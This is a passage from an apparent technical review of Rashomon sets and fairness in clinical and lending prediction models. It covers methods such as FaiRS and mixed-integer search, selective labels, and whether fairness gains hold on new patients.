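| Decision trees, yes-or-no inputs | TreeFARMS, SORTD | Complete | About ten minutes for 253,680 records | Hospital records of patients with diabetes (SORTD) |
| Decision trees, yes-or-no inputs | PRAXIS | Nearly complete where checked | Under a second on the same records | Diabetes data, for speed and completeness |
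| Decision trees, continuous inputs | ArborEnum | Complete, or nearly so in the fast version | Six hours or six seconds on bank data | Benchmark datasets |
| Additive models | Ellipsoid | Approximation of the whole set for chosen steps | One optimisation, then quick calculations | Additive models already predict outcomes from medical records |
| Risk scores | FasterRisk | Partial | Minutes | Mortality scores for critical care |
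| Rule sets | Search or even sampling | Complete, or a nearly even sample | Rises steeply with the tolerance | None in the tests |
| Boosted trees | RashomonGB | Partial, coverage unknown | m × T small training runs | General tabular and image data |
| Neural networks | Retraining, dropout, weight perturbation | Partial, coverage unknown | A full training run per model, or very little for dropout and perturbation | Image networks (dropout) |

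In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin and colleagues argue that having many good models lets users add requirements such as fairness without losing performance. Clinicians often can't state everything they want in advance. With a list of good models, they can check the existing models against each new requirement instead of training again, as the usual approach requires. Heile and colleagues make the same case for PRAXIS.

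The main objection is that having many good models makes individual predictions look arbitrary. Hsu and colleagues call this abundance a mixed blessing because equally accurate models can give the same person conflicting predictions. A hospital that chooses the fairest model therefore also chooses which of those predictions the person receives.

A list of good models may not include one that meets a further requirement. Among the ten million best trees for the Adult income data, Arslan and colleagues found none with a sensitivity gap between women and men below two percentage points. They also compared SORTD with STreeD, a program that searches directly for the most accurate tree within a fairness limit. STreeD was faster on the hospital records of patients with diabetes (36 seconds, against 58 for SORTD) and on Dutch census data (9 seconds against 79), but SORTD was faster on German credit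 data (3 seconds against 32). A hospital that already knows its fairness limit may therefore do just as well without a list. A list is more useful when clinicians need to see the alternatives before they know what they want.

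## Searching directly for the fairest and least fair good model

A hospital that wants only the fairest good model can search for it directly, without listing the other good models. It can use an optimisation program to minimise disparity subject to a loss of at most ε, which returns a single model.

Running the program a second time to maximise disparity gives the other end of the range. Disparity here is signed, for example group A's rate minus group B's. If the good models range from 3 to 12 percentage points, they all favour the same group. If they range from −5 to 12, some favour one group and some the other, and there may well be one close to zero. The range also shows how the baseline model compares with other good models. If the range is 3 to 12 points and the baseline is at 11, it is nearly as unequal as a good model can be.

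Dai and colleagues' knapsack solution finds the fairest list of predictions, but a hospital needs a model it can apply to new patients. Two methods search for such a model directly. One retrains ordinary models many times with different weights, and the other counts every error exactly. Researchers tested both on credit, income and criminal justice data, so none of the results below are clinical.

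### FaiRS: a series of weighted training problems

Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, introduced FaiRS (Fairness in the Rashomon Set). It measures disparity by

disparity(f) = β₀ E[f(X) | S₀] + β₁ E[f(X) | S₁].

Here f(X) is a patient's predicted risk, E[f(X) | S] is the average predicted risk in a set of patients S, and the analyst chooses β₀ and β₁. With β₀ = −1 and β₁ = 1, the formula gives the gap in average predicted risk between S₀ and S₁. This gap is a version of statistical parity if S₀ and S₁ are the two groups, and a version of equal opportunity if they contain only the patients in each group who had the outcome. Setting β₀ to zero leaves the average predicted risk of one group, which the analyst can then raise or lower.

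Two groups can have the same average predicted risk but be flagged at different rates. If everyone in group A has a predicted risk of 0.4, while half of group B has 0.1 and half has 0.7, both groups average 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 would flag nobody in A and half of B.

FaiRS sets the tolerance as a relative increase over the loss of an existing model. It requires only that model's average loss, not its formula or individual predictions. A hospital could therefore look for a fairer alternative to a vendor's model without knowing how that model works.

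The search covers randomised predictors, which choose a model by chance for each patient. This makes the problem easier to solve, because the loss and disparity of a mixture are weighted averages of those of its models. Of the three candidate models in the first section, the second has an accuracy of 81.0% and a disparity of 4 points, and the third has 78.0% and 1 point. If the hospital requires an accuracy of at least 80.5%, the second is the fairest single model it can use. Using the second model for five in six patients, chosen at random, and the third for the rest gives an accuracy of 80.5% and a disparity of 3.5 points.

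To find the best mixture Q, FaiRS combines disparity and loss in one expression, called the Lagrangian:

disparity(Q) + λ (loss(Q) − ε),

where ε is now the highest loss allowed. The multiplier λ is the price of exceeding that limit. FaiRS alternates between training a model and adjusting the price:

1. Train the model that makes the expression smallest at the current λ.
2. If the model's loss is above ε, raise λ. If it is below ε, lower λ.
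3. Repeat until neither step can improve the result by more than a small amount, then mix all the trained models in equal shares.

The first step is an ordinary training problem in which some mistakes count more than others. Suppose groups A and B are equally large, the model flags more patients in A, and the aim is to narrow that gap. On a suitable scale, flagging anyone in A adds 2 to the expression, because it widens the gap, and flagging anyone in B subtracts 2. A correct flag also subtracts λ, and a false alarm adds λ. Flagging a patient in A with risk p therefore changes the expression by 2 + λ(1 − 2p) on average, which lowers it only if p is above 1/2 + 1/λ. For a patient in B, the cut-off is 1/2 − 1/λ.

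With λ = 10, the cut-offs are 0.6 and 0.4, the same ones that closed the gap in the earlier example with ten patients. A model without group membership among its inputs can't apply separate cut-offs, so the weights instead push it to rely more on inputs that narrow the gap and less on those that widen it.

For predicted risks, FaiRS solves this problem at many thresholds at once. In the experiments, it used 40 copies of each record, one per threshold, and ran for at most 500 rounds. A final step reduces the mixture to at most two models while keeping the same guarantees.

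Coston and colleagues prove that the result comes close to the lowest attainable disparity given enough data from each group. The proof requires an accurate solution to every weighted training problem, but in practice they used a faster approximation. It generally worked well but lost more performance on some datasets than others.

Randomisation is a serious drawback in practice. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, object that a rejected loan applicant could get approval by applying again. Similarly, a patient who returned to a hospital with the same symptoms and measurements could get a different prediction. The hospital could avoid this by always using one of the two models, but that model might exceed the tolerance or have a larger disparity than the mixture.

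### When only tested patients have a recorded outcome

Every method so far assumes that the hospital knows which patients had the outcome. Often it knows this only for patients for whom clinicians made a certain decision, such as to order a test. This problem is called selective labels. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists diagnosis and laboratory testing among its examples. Medical statisticians have long studied a closely related problem called verification bias.

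Acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart, is a good example. The counts below are invented. Suppose 100 men and 100 women who arrive with chest pain have the syndrome, but doctors test only 90 of these men and 50 of these women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease and took the test | 90 | 50 |
| Of these, flagged by the model | 81 | 45 |
| Have the disease but took no test | 10 | 50 |
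| Of these, flagged by the model | 4 | 15 |
| Sensitivity among tested patients | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity among all patients | 85% | 60% |

The hospital's records show no gap in sensitivity, but the real gap is 25 points. Choosing a model by its disparity among tested patients could therefore favour one that misses many women.

In some records, everyone without a diagnosis is counted as healthy, which makes this worse. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) cites an estimate that 29% of Americans with diabetes but no health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. A model trained on diagnoses underestimates the risk for both groups, and more so for uninsured people if it uses insurance status as an input.

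As *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out, statistical parity does not depend on outcomes, so analysts can measure it for everyone. But they still need outcomes to calculate a model's loss, which determines whether the model belongs to the Rashomon set.

FaiRS fills in the missing outcomes by extrapolation. It first trains an outcome model on tested patients to estimate μ(x), the probability of disease for a patient with recorded data x. It then applies this model to the others. One version fills in only the missing outcomes. Another replaces the known outcomes too, so that a tested patient who had the disease might count as 0.3 of a case instead of one. For a model that produces flags, the estimated sensitivity in a group is

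sum of μ(x) over flagged patients / sum of μ(x) over all patients.

If the estimates are right, they add up to about 100 women with the disease in the example, of whom about 60 were flagged. The hospital would then see the gap that did not show up in its records.

The extrapolation assumes no unmeasured confounding, meaning that among patients with the same recorded data, those whom doctors tested have the same risk as those they didn't. It also assumes that every kind of patient has some chance of being tested. If doctors never test anyone under 30, there are no test results from which to estimate the risk of patients that young.

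The first assumption is hard to defend in an emergency department, where a doctor may order a test because a patient looks pale and sweaty, but nobody records those signs. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines this problem in models that predict acute coronary syndrome from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors may test a patient with a normal ECG because of other signs of disease, so a normal ECG can appear to carry a higher risk among tested patients than it does among untested ones.

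Extrapolating from the tested patients would therefore overestimate the risk of the others. If doctors require stronger signs before testing women than before testing men, the error will probably be larger for women, and the estimated disparity will be wrong too. Recording the doctors' reasons for testing would help. A hospital can't check the assumption from its existing records alone, but it could do so by testing a random sample of patients who would normally go untested.

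### What FaiRS found on loans and reoffending

Coston and colleagues tested FaiRS on 7,414 applications for personal loans at an Australian bank, comparing applicants from disadvantaged regions with all other applicants. The bank had funded 44.9% of the applications and had default data only for those. The researchers simulated both the funding decisions and the defaults from the application data so that every application had an outcome.

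With extrapolation, FaiRS reduced the gap in average predicted risk while keeping an AUC comparable to the benchmark's. Measuring disparities only among funded applicants understated them for every method. But the simulation used only the recorded application data, so the assumption of no unmeasured confounding was true by design. The experiment therefore shows that extrapolation can work when this assumption holds, but it doesn't show how badly extrapolation fails when the assumption is false.

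The second experiment concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. Coston and colleagues searched among logistic regressions that used age and number of prior offences and whose loss on the training data was at most 1% above that of COMPAS. The figures below are the average predicted risk for Black defendants in the test data minus the average for white defendants.

| Defendants compared | Lowest among good models | Highest among good models | COMPAS |
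|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Those who reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Those who did not | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

COMPAS was more unequal than any of the good models found, which is possible because it uses other inputs and is outside the class of models that FaiRS searched. The ranges in the last two rows do not include zero, so within this class the researchers could reduce those gaps but not remove them.

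The low-disparity models compare less well with the best logistic regression than with COMPAS. In the search over all defendants, the least unequal model had a test loss of 0.095, compared with 0.102 for COMPAS. But its loss was about 40% higher than that of the most unequal model in the same set, which was 0.067. A hospital that uses a weak existing tool as its reference could overlook a similar gap, so it should also compare its chosen model with the best one it can train.

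### Counting errors exactly with a mixed-integer programme

FaiRS uses a smooth loss in these experiments because it is easier to minimise. Langlade and colleagues instead count wrong predictions directly, giving each person a loss of 0 or 1. They argue that smooth losses make the Rashomon set look too small and so understate how much fairness can vary.

Suppose a patient who needs admission gets a predicted risk of 45% from one model and 1% from another. At a threshold of 50%, each model makes one error, but the logistic loss is 0.80 for the first and 4.61 for the second. A tolerance in logistic loss could exclude the second model even if it makes no more errors overall. This is a good reason to count errors if staff see only a flag. If they see the predicted risk, the difference between 45% and 1% matters.

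The researchers write the search as a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. They apply it first to scoring systems, which add up points and compare the total with a cut-off. The unknowns are:

- the points wⱼ for each input, chosen from 0, ±1, ±2, ±5, ±10, ±20, ±30 and ±50;
- an error marker zᵢ for each person, equal to 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right;
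- the prediction ŷᵢ for each person, equal to 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise.

With groups G₁ and G₂, the programme minimises the statistical parity difference

(sum of ŷᵢ in G₁) / |G₁| − (sum of ŷᵢ in G₂) / |G₂|

subject to two main limits. At most α coefficients can be non-zero, and the share of errors, (1/N) Σ zᵢ, can be at most the best model's share plus ε. A first run finds the best model, a second finds the lowest difference, and a third finds the highest.

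The programme also has to tie each error marker to the points. Let sᵢ be a person's total score after subtracting the cut-off, and let yᵢ be +1 if the person had the outcome and −1 if not. The prediction is right when yᵢsᵢ is positive. For a large constant M and a small positive constant γ, the two conditions are

M zᵢ ≥ γ − yᵢsᵢ and M(1 − zᵢ) ≥ yᵢsᵢ.

The first constraint forces zᵢ to be 1 when the prediction is wrong, and the second forces it to be 0 when the prediction is right. Ordinary training needs only the first, because minimising errors already keeps zᵢ at 0 for correct predictions. A program that minimises disparity needs both, because it calculates ŷᵢ from zᵢ. Without the second constraint, it could reduce the measured disparity by setting zᵢ to 1 for a correct prediction, which would change ŷᵢ without changing the model.

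A solver, a general program for such problems, then searches the possible values. Like TreeFARMS, it uses lower bounds to discard many models at once. During the search, it has a model with a known disparity and a lower bound on the disparity of every model in the class. If the model's disparity is 5 points and the bound is 2, the minimum disparity is between 2 and 5 points. When the two are equal, the solver has proved that its model is the fairest in the class.

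A decision diagram resembles a decision tree whose branches can rejoin. In these diagrams, each question compares a weighted sum of inputs with a cut-off, so even one question can replace a whole scoring system. The search uses the same objective and limit on errors, but it needs extra variables to record which questions the diagram uses and which path each person takes through it.

### Results on credit-card default

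Langlade and colleagues tested both model types on predicting which credit-card clients in Taiwan would default. They trained the models on five random samples of 500 records each. The table shows the share of men predicted to default minus the share of women, on the training data. Negative values mean the model predicts default more often for women. Each figure is the average over the five samples, with its standard deviation.

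| | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring system, up to 15 coefficients: lowest | −0.160 ± 0.060 | −0.185 ± 0.062 | −0.215 ± 0.057 | −0.236 ± 0.048 |
| Scoring system, up to 15 coefficients: highest | 0.059 ± 0.099 | 0.077 ± 0.094 | 0.120 ± 0.077 | 0.137 ± 0.072 |
| Scoring system, up to 9 coefficients: lowest | No model | −0.098 ± 0.068 | −0.124 ± 0.063 | −0.176 ± 0.067 |
| Scoring system, up to 9 coefficients: highest | No model | −0.017 ± 0.110 | −0.009 ± 0.108 | 0.053 ± 0.057 |
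| Decision diagram, up to 7 questions: lowest | −0.279 ± 0.139 | −0.280 ± 0.138 | −0.310 ± 0.112 | −0.330 ± 0.103 |
| Decision diagram, up to 7 questions: highest | 0.193 ± 0.090 | 0.200 ± 0.087 | 0.229 ± 0.084 | 0.244 ± 0.079 |

At the 1% tolerance, the range for scoring systems runs from −0.160 to 0.059, about 22 percentage points wide. For decision diagrams it runs from −0.279 to 0.193, about 47 points wide. A lender could therefore choose a good diagram that predicts default much more often for women than for men, or the reverse.

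As explained earlier, the 1% is a share of the distance from the best model's loss to a trivial classifier's, not one percentage point of accuracy. About 22% of the clients in the full dataset defaulted, so a trivial classifier makes around 110 errors in 500 records. The researchers print one scoring system from the 20% set that makes 79 errors, so the best one makes at most 79, and probably at least 70. One per cent of the distance is then less than half an error, so the 1% set contains only models that tie with the best one on the training sample.

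Exact ties on 500 records are weak evidence that models are equally good. The range also depends heavily on which 500 people are in the sample, as the large standard deviations show. For scoring systems at the 1% tolerance, the standard deviation of the upper end (0.099) is larger than its average (0.059), so in some samples even the good model least favourable to men may have predicted default more often for women.

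On the COMPAS data, increasing the training sample from 500 to 4,000 records narrowed the range between the fairest and least fair good models. With 500 records, some good scoring systems had equal sensitivity for African-American and other defendants, except among very short systems. With 4,000, every scoring system within the 20% tolerance had higher sensitivity for African-Americans, whatever its length, so the small samples had made equal sensitivity look easier to achieve than it was.

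### Shorter scores leave less choice

Clinicians who add up a score at the bedside want few items, and this restricts how fair the score can be. On the credit data, cutting the limit from 15 coefficients to nine narrowed the range at the 5% tolerance from 26 points to 8. The cut-off counts as a coefficient, so nine coefficients usually means eight items. At the 1% tolerance, no score that short was accurate enough.

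This is probably because a short score has few substitutes for a predictor that disadvantages one group. The range for decision diagrams narrowed much less, because each question can combine many inputs. Reducing the limit from seven questions to four narrowed it only from 47 points to 45 at the 1% tolerance. But a question that combines many inputs is hard to understand and even harder to calculate by hand.

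Langlade and colleagues conclude that with at most nine coefficients and a 10% tolerance, predicting default more often for women is provably unavoidable on these data. Their results support this only weakly, because the upper end averages −0.009 across the five samples, with a standard deviation of 0.108. In some samples, the solver probably found a good short score that predicted default more often for men.

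The effect was stronger on COMPAS. Scoring systems within the 1% tolerance needed at least 14 coefficients, while the 20% tolerance allowed systems with only five. Even the least unequal of these five-coefficient systems predicted reoffending more often for African-Americans than for everyone else, by an average of 18.7 percentage points.

The effect also depends on the fairness measure. On income data with a 20% tolerance, every good scoring system with fewer than 20 coefficients predicted a high income for a larger share of men than of women, on average over the samples. Yet some of the short systems had a higher sensitivity for women. A hospital designing a bedside score could run the search for scores with five, eight and twelve items and see how much the extra items lower the smallest attainable disparity. Adding two items might be worthwhile if it made the score much fairer, though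 no clinical study has yet measured this reduction with the exact method.

### What a certificate covers

When the solver finishes, its proof covers only one class of models, one sample and one set of limits. Proving that every eight-item score favours one group does not rule out a fair decision diagram, or a fair score with an extra input. A proof on one sample also does not show that a model chosen for its fairness will stay fair for new patients.

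Gillis and colleagues search linear classifiers, which flag a person if a weighted sum of inputs is high enough. They acknowledge the first restriction by calling a proof that no fairer linear classifier exists a "localised refutation". Lenders can extend the refutation by searching other classes of model and richer data. Such proofs matter in American lending law because a lender may be liable if another model would serve its business equally well and discriminate less.

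Their programme also limits performance in a way that would suit hospitals. It requires both the false negative rate and the false positive rate to be no worse than the baseline's, apart from a small allowance when the baseline is a different type of model. These separate limits prevent a model from missing 20 more patients in exchange for raising 20 fewer false alarms, which a limit on overall accuracy would allow.

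Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits on three consumer-finance datasets, with a time limit of one hour each. They found a fairer model every time, and in 14 audits the solver proved that its model was the fairest. In one audit of a logistic regression, the solver ran out of time but had already found a model that cut the gap in false negative rates from 13.9 to 3.3 points.

Some of these improvements may come from overfitting. On the German credit data, the baseline logistic regression wrongly rejected 36% of the applicants who would have repaid. The alternative rejected none of them, so it had no gap in wrong rejections between women and men, and it made slightly fewer wrong approvals. But the search had 56 inputs and only about 200 people to fit, so it probably found a model that matched those particular people. The solver's proof would be correct for them, but the model might do much worse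 on anyone else.

Larger samples reduce this risk but make a proof harder to get. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) extended Langlade and colleagues' programme to more than two groups and ran it on 10,135 release records from Catalan prisons. Their version tracks only the highest and lowest error rates across groups instead of comparing every pair. For the ten subgroups by race and sex in the Boston admission data, it would need 20 limits for each error rate instead of 45 pairwise comparisons.

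The solver did not prove optimality within four hours for the most accurate model or within two hours for the fairest. Its best models were still useful, because within a tolerance of one percentage point of balanced error, the largest gap in error rates between groups was at most 5 points on later releases. But without a proof, a fairer scoring system may exist, and the tolerance is measured from the most accurate model found, which may not be the most accurate possible.

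The Boston admission models used about 293,000 training visits, almost 30 times as many records. A hospital with that much data could run the exact search on a sample of its patients, use FaiRS on all of them, or accept the best model found when time runs out. The exact programmes also take the recorded outcomes as given. If a hospital runs one only on patients whom its doctors chose to test, even a completed proof applies only to those patients.

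## Whether a fairness gain holds for new patients

A hospital that picks the fairest of many models will usually see a larger gap between groups in new patients than the one it first measured. Every measured gap includes some chance error, which probably made the chosen model look fairer than it is and won't carry over to new patients. How much of the fairness gain remains depends mostly on the size of the groups and how much the new patients differ from the old ones.

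### How noise makes a model look fair

Suppose ten subgroups by race and sex each have 50 patients who need admission, and a model's true sensitivity is 0.72 in all ten. The standard error of the measured sensitivity in each subgroup is

√(0.72 × 0.28 / 50) ≈ 0.063.

The largest and smallest of ten independent, roughly normal values differ by about 3.1 standard errors on average. The hospital would therefore measure an average gap of about 0.20 between the best-served and worst-served subgroups, even though the true gap is zero. The measured gap would exceed 0.28 one time in 20.

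Suppose the hospital compares 100 such models, all perfectly fair, with independent errors. The smallest measured gap would be about 9 points, and the hospital might report that it had cut the disparity by more than half, from 20 points. On new samples of the same size, the chosen model's measured gap would average 20 points, like those of the other 99.

In that example, noise makes every measured gap too large, including the chosen model's. When a real gap exists, choosing the model with the smallest measured gap can hide it. Suppose each of two groups has 50 patients with the outcome, and 100 models all have a true sensitivity gap of 10 points. The standard error of the difference is about 9 points. If the errors were independent across models, a few models would probably show a gap of less than one point.

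In practice the errors are correlated, because the hospital tests all its models on the same patients. If several patients in one subgroup have unusual symptoms, most of the models will miss them. For 100 models with the same true gap, whose errors have correlation ρ, the lowest measured gap (keeping its sign) is too low by about

2.5 × standard error × √(1 − ρ).

With a standard error of 9 points, that is 22 points if ρ is 0 and 7 points if ρ is 0.9. Members of a Rashomon set often make similar predictions, so 7 points may be closer to the truth. But correlation does not reduce the error that all the models share. A comparison of two models on the same patients is therefore more reliable than the estimated size of either model's gap.

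FAIM's separate test visits avoid this selection bias, but a solver's proof on training data does not.

### Why past data cannot settle the matter

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) uses an extreme example to show that good results on existing data can mean little. A rule memorises the development data and flags exactly the people who had the outcome, then flags everyone who arrives later. This rule is useless, even though it has perfect accuracy on the old data and zero disparity on the new data. There is no clear line between it and ordinary flexible models, since a nearest-neighbour model also fits its training data perfectly. The paper is about American discrimination law, but the argument applies to any search for a fairer model.

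They conclude that a less discriminatory model must be defined by its expected future performance. There must be good reason to expect that it will be at least as accurate as the original and have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. Data not used in the search can provide that reason. Without such data, people have to rely on judgement, for example that a simple model is more likely to perform as well on new data than a complex one with the same results. Within one class of models, developers can reasonably compare measured results on representative data, which suits a Rashomon set of logistic regressions or small trees.

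Laufer and colleagues also calculate when equal selection rates become mathematically impossible. They define a model's utility as its true positive rate minus λ times its false positive rate, where λ is the weight on false alarms. If group 1 has the higher outcome rate, statistical parity is compatible with any utility up to

U\* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (difference in outcome rates).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people with and without the outcome. For the invented admission table in the first section, with λ = 1, U\* is 1 − (1,000/1,400) × 0.2 = 0.86. The model in that table has a utility of 0.60, so there must be a rule that is just as useful and flags both groups equally often. But the calculation allows any assignment of flags, including one based on knowing who will need a bed, so it can disprove a claim that equality is impossible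 but can't show that a hospital could train such a model.

Computation is also a weak limit. Finding the least discriminatory rule is NP-hard in general, like the knapsack problem of Dai and colleagues, but Laufer and colleagues prove that an efficient method can get arbitrarily close to it if the true probabilities are known. The harder problem for a hospital is estimating those probabilities from a limited number of patients.

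### What happened to fairness gains out of sample

Laufer and colleagues tested a simple search on two non-clinical datasets. They trained 10,000 models of each type by resampling the training data or changing the random seed. They then searched up to 100 of these models at a time, picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on evaluation data, and measured its gap on separate test data. The table compares the chosen model with the average of the models searched.

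| Data and model | Change in the gap, in points | How often the chosen model was also the fairest on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Adult income, decision tree | −4.5 | 73% |
| Adult income, logistic regression | −1.7 | 64% |
| Adult income, random forest, resampled | −1.0 | 37% |
| Adult income, random forest, new seeds | −0.6 | 30% |
| German Credit, decision tree | −0.2 | 1% |
| German Credit, logistic regression | −1.4 | 2% |
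| German Credit, random forest, resampled | −0.6 | 1% |
| German Credit, random forest, new seeds | +0.2 | Under 1% |

All four reductions on the income data were statistically significant, but none of the changes on German Credit were. German Credit is a small dataset with a small gap to begin with, and the search there found the fairest of 100 models about as often as a random guess would, which is 1% of the time. On the income data, the random forests gained a little utility, while the logistic regression lost about two points.

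Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, warn that developers could exploit this noise or be misled by it. Their term comes from p-hacking, which means reanalysing data until a result looks statistically significant. Using Boston mortgage data, they trained four types of model to reduce the gap in positive predictions between women and men, and repeated this for ten random splits into training and test data. Logistic regression had an average gap of 20.1 points, about twice that of any other type. On its best split, however, its gap was 6.7 points, the lowest of the four. A developer who looked only at that split would have picked logistic regression as the fairest type, although it was the least fair on average.

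A developer can get a similar effect without changing the model. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) show that different ways of evaluating the same model can produce very different values of a fairness metric.

### A test that survives the search

Auerbach and colleagues offer a good answer to this problem. Their test of whether an existing algorithm can be improved stays valid however many models the analyst searches. It works as follows:

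1. Split the patients at random, for example into two halves.
2. Search one half for a promising alternative, by any method.
3. On the other half, test whether the alternative is more accurate for each of two groups and has a smaller gap between them. The bootstrap, which redraws the patients many times, shows how much each result could vary by chance. All three improvements have to be significant.
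4. Repeat with new random splits and take the median p-value. At the 5% level, conclude that an improvement exists only if the median is below 0.025.

The repetition guards against a lucky split, and against an analyst who keeps splitting the data until they get the result they want. The researchers prove that, with enough repetitions, such manipulation is less likely to succeed than with a single split. Seven repetitions are enough in the simplest case, with independent p-values and a 5% significance level.

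Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues had studied, which a large academic hospital used to enrol patients in a programme for people with complex health needs. The data covered 43,202 White and 5,582 Black patients. The algorithm automatically enrolled patients with risk scores in the top 3%. Auerbach and colleagues measured accuracy for each group by the average number of active chronic illnesses its enrolled patients had in the following year, and disparity by the gap between the two averages. A large gap means that patients in one group had to be sicker to be enrolled.

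In the first of seven splits, the Black patients enrolled by the hospital's algorithm averaged 6.33 illnesses and the White patients 5.14. A random forest that enrolled the same share of patients raised these averages to 7.44 and 7.35, cutting the gap from 1.19 to 0.09. Over all seven splits, the gap averaged about 1.4 with the hospital's algorithm and 0.25 with the alternative, and the median p-value was 0.0001. The test supported a reduction in disparity of up to 64% with no loss of accuracy for either group.

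This is strong clinical evidence that a fairness gain can hold for patients whose data were not used in the search, but the case was favourable. The hospital's algorithm predicted costs, while the alternatives predicted illness, and the researchers judged both against illness. When they judged accuracy against costs instead, the test no longer established an improvement. Most of the gain therefore probably came from predicting illness instead of costs, rather than from choosing among nearly optimal models for the same outcome.

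The test's conclusion also applies to the search method rather than to any one model. Auerbach and colleagues recommend that a hospital wanting a replacement model rerun the search on all its data, which leaves no unseen patients for testing the final model. If the test finds no fairer alternative, the reason may be a weak search. The test's mathematical guarantee also assumes that the alternative's gap is not close to zero, which is a problem when the aim is to remove the gap. In their simulations, however, the test still worked reasonably well when the gap was close to zero. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a related test for data in which some outcomes are missing because of earlier decisions.

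### Other hospitals and later years

Random splits of one hospital's records show how well a model performs on similar patients. At another hospital, a different mix of cases can change the gap in sensitivity between groups, even if the model detects each type of case at the same rate. Suppose a model detects 90% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones, whatever the patient's group. At the first hospital, 60% of the cases in both groups are severe, so sensitivity is 74% for each and the gap is zero. At the second, 80% of group A's cases are severe but only 40% of group B's. Sensitivity is then 82% for A and 66% for B, a gap of 16 points.

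Black and colleagues found large changes of this kind in mortgage and income data. They trained models on one area of greater Boston and tested them on a more rural one, then trained models on California and tested them on Tennessee. The gap in positive predictions grew in all eight comparisons. For logistic regression on the mortgage data, it rose from 8.7 to 30.6 points. In both cases, the fairest model in the original area was no longer the fairest in the new one.

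Clinical researchers seldom check whether a fairness gain holds for new patients. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviews 78 studies, of which 27 tested their model at a centre that had not supplied training data. Accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 points at those centres. Only 11 studies compared results across groups of mothers, and none finalised a method for reducing disparities and then tested it on patients who arrived later.

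The most direct recent evidence comes from *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (Kumar and Rose, 2026), which studied deaths in hospital among patients with heart failure. Kumar and Rose trained models on records from Boston or from Stanford in 2016–2019, then tested them on Stanford patients from 2021–2024. They tried to help under-represented groups by giving their records more weight, duplicating them, or adding artificial patients. Whether this improved fairness depended on the type of model and on how closely the new patients resembled the training data.

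Their simulations suggest why. All of these methods only added noise when the inputs had the same relationship to the outcome in both groups. When the relationship differed, most of them raised the AUC for the under-represented group, but sensitivity improved less consistently. A hospital rarely knows whether the relationship differs between its own patient groups.

*Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* found similarly uneven effects in intensive care. At one of its 12 hospitals, adding training data from any other source improved accuracy for White and Black patients but reduced it for patients recorded as "other". Neither a subgroup's share of the added data nor the similarity between the two hospitals' patients reliably predicted who would benefit. Each hospital contributed only 400 test patients, so noise may explain some of the unevenness.

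Local retraining improves overall performance more reliably than fairness. In *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, researchers applied an existing model of prolonged opioid use to patients in the US Veterans Health Administration. Retraining raised the model's AUC, but disparities persisted for Hispanic patients, patients with earlier opioid exposure and those with severe comorbidities.

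A very large sample makes a fairness gap easier to see but doesn't remove it. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) tested a diabetes model on 1.28 million people from outside its training data. The model's AUC was 0.717, and the study found disparities by age and body mass index.

Recalibrating a model on local patients is a less demanding option, and the intensive care study found that combining it with extra data worked best for subgroups. But recalibration still needs enough patients. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (Cavus, 2026) found on credit data that recalibrating well-calibrated models could increase their calibration error, because flexible methods fitted the noise in small samples.

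None of these studies chose a fairer model from a Rashomon set at one hospital and tested it at another. Liu and colleagues built separate FAIM models for Boston and Singapore, so they showed that the method worked in both places but did not test whether a model chosen in one would keep its fairness gain in the other.

### Choosing for stability and limited capacity

Zhang, Tran and Weng (2025), in *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework*, propose two tools for choosing among equally good clinical models when data are scarce. Intervention Efficiency compares the number of patients with the outcome that a model finds with the number that random selection would find, given the same number of places. If a share π of patients have the outcome and there are places for a share γ, then

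IE = [sp + (γ − s)(π − sp)/(1 − s)] / (γπ), with s = min(γ, πr/p).

Here p is the model's precision, r its sensitivity, and s the share of patients who get a place because the model flagged them. The hospital fills any leftover places at random.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the outcome. Model X flags 100 patients, 60 of them correctly, and model Y flags 200, 80 of them correctly. Each model's score is the number of patients with the outcome it finds, divided by the number random selection finds. With 50 places, random selection finds 5, X finds 30 and Y finds 20, so X scores 6 and Y scores 4. With 200 places, random selection finds 20. X finds its 60 plus about 4 more when the remaining 100 places are filled at random from unflagged patients, for a score of 3.2, and Y finds 80, for a score of 4. Which model scores higher therefore depends on capacity. The formula treats all flagged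 patients alike, so it undervalues a model that ranks the most likely cases first.

The Perturbation Validation Framework checks whether a model's performance holds up when the data contain small errors. It makes many copies of the validation set and adds noise to each patient's inputs, for example by shifting a blood pressure slightly or occasionally switching a category, but leaves the outcomes unchanged. It then scores every model on every copy, without retraining, and picks the model with the best cautious summary of its scores, such as the 25th percentile.

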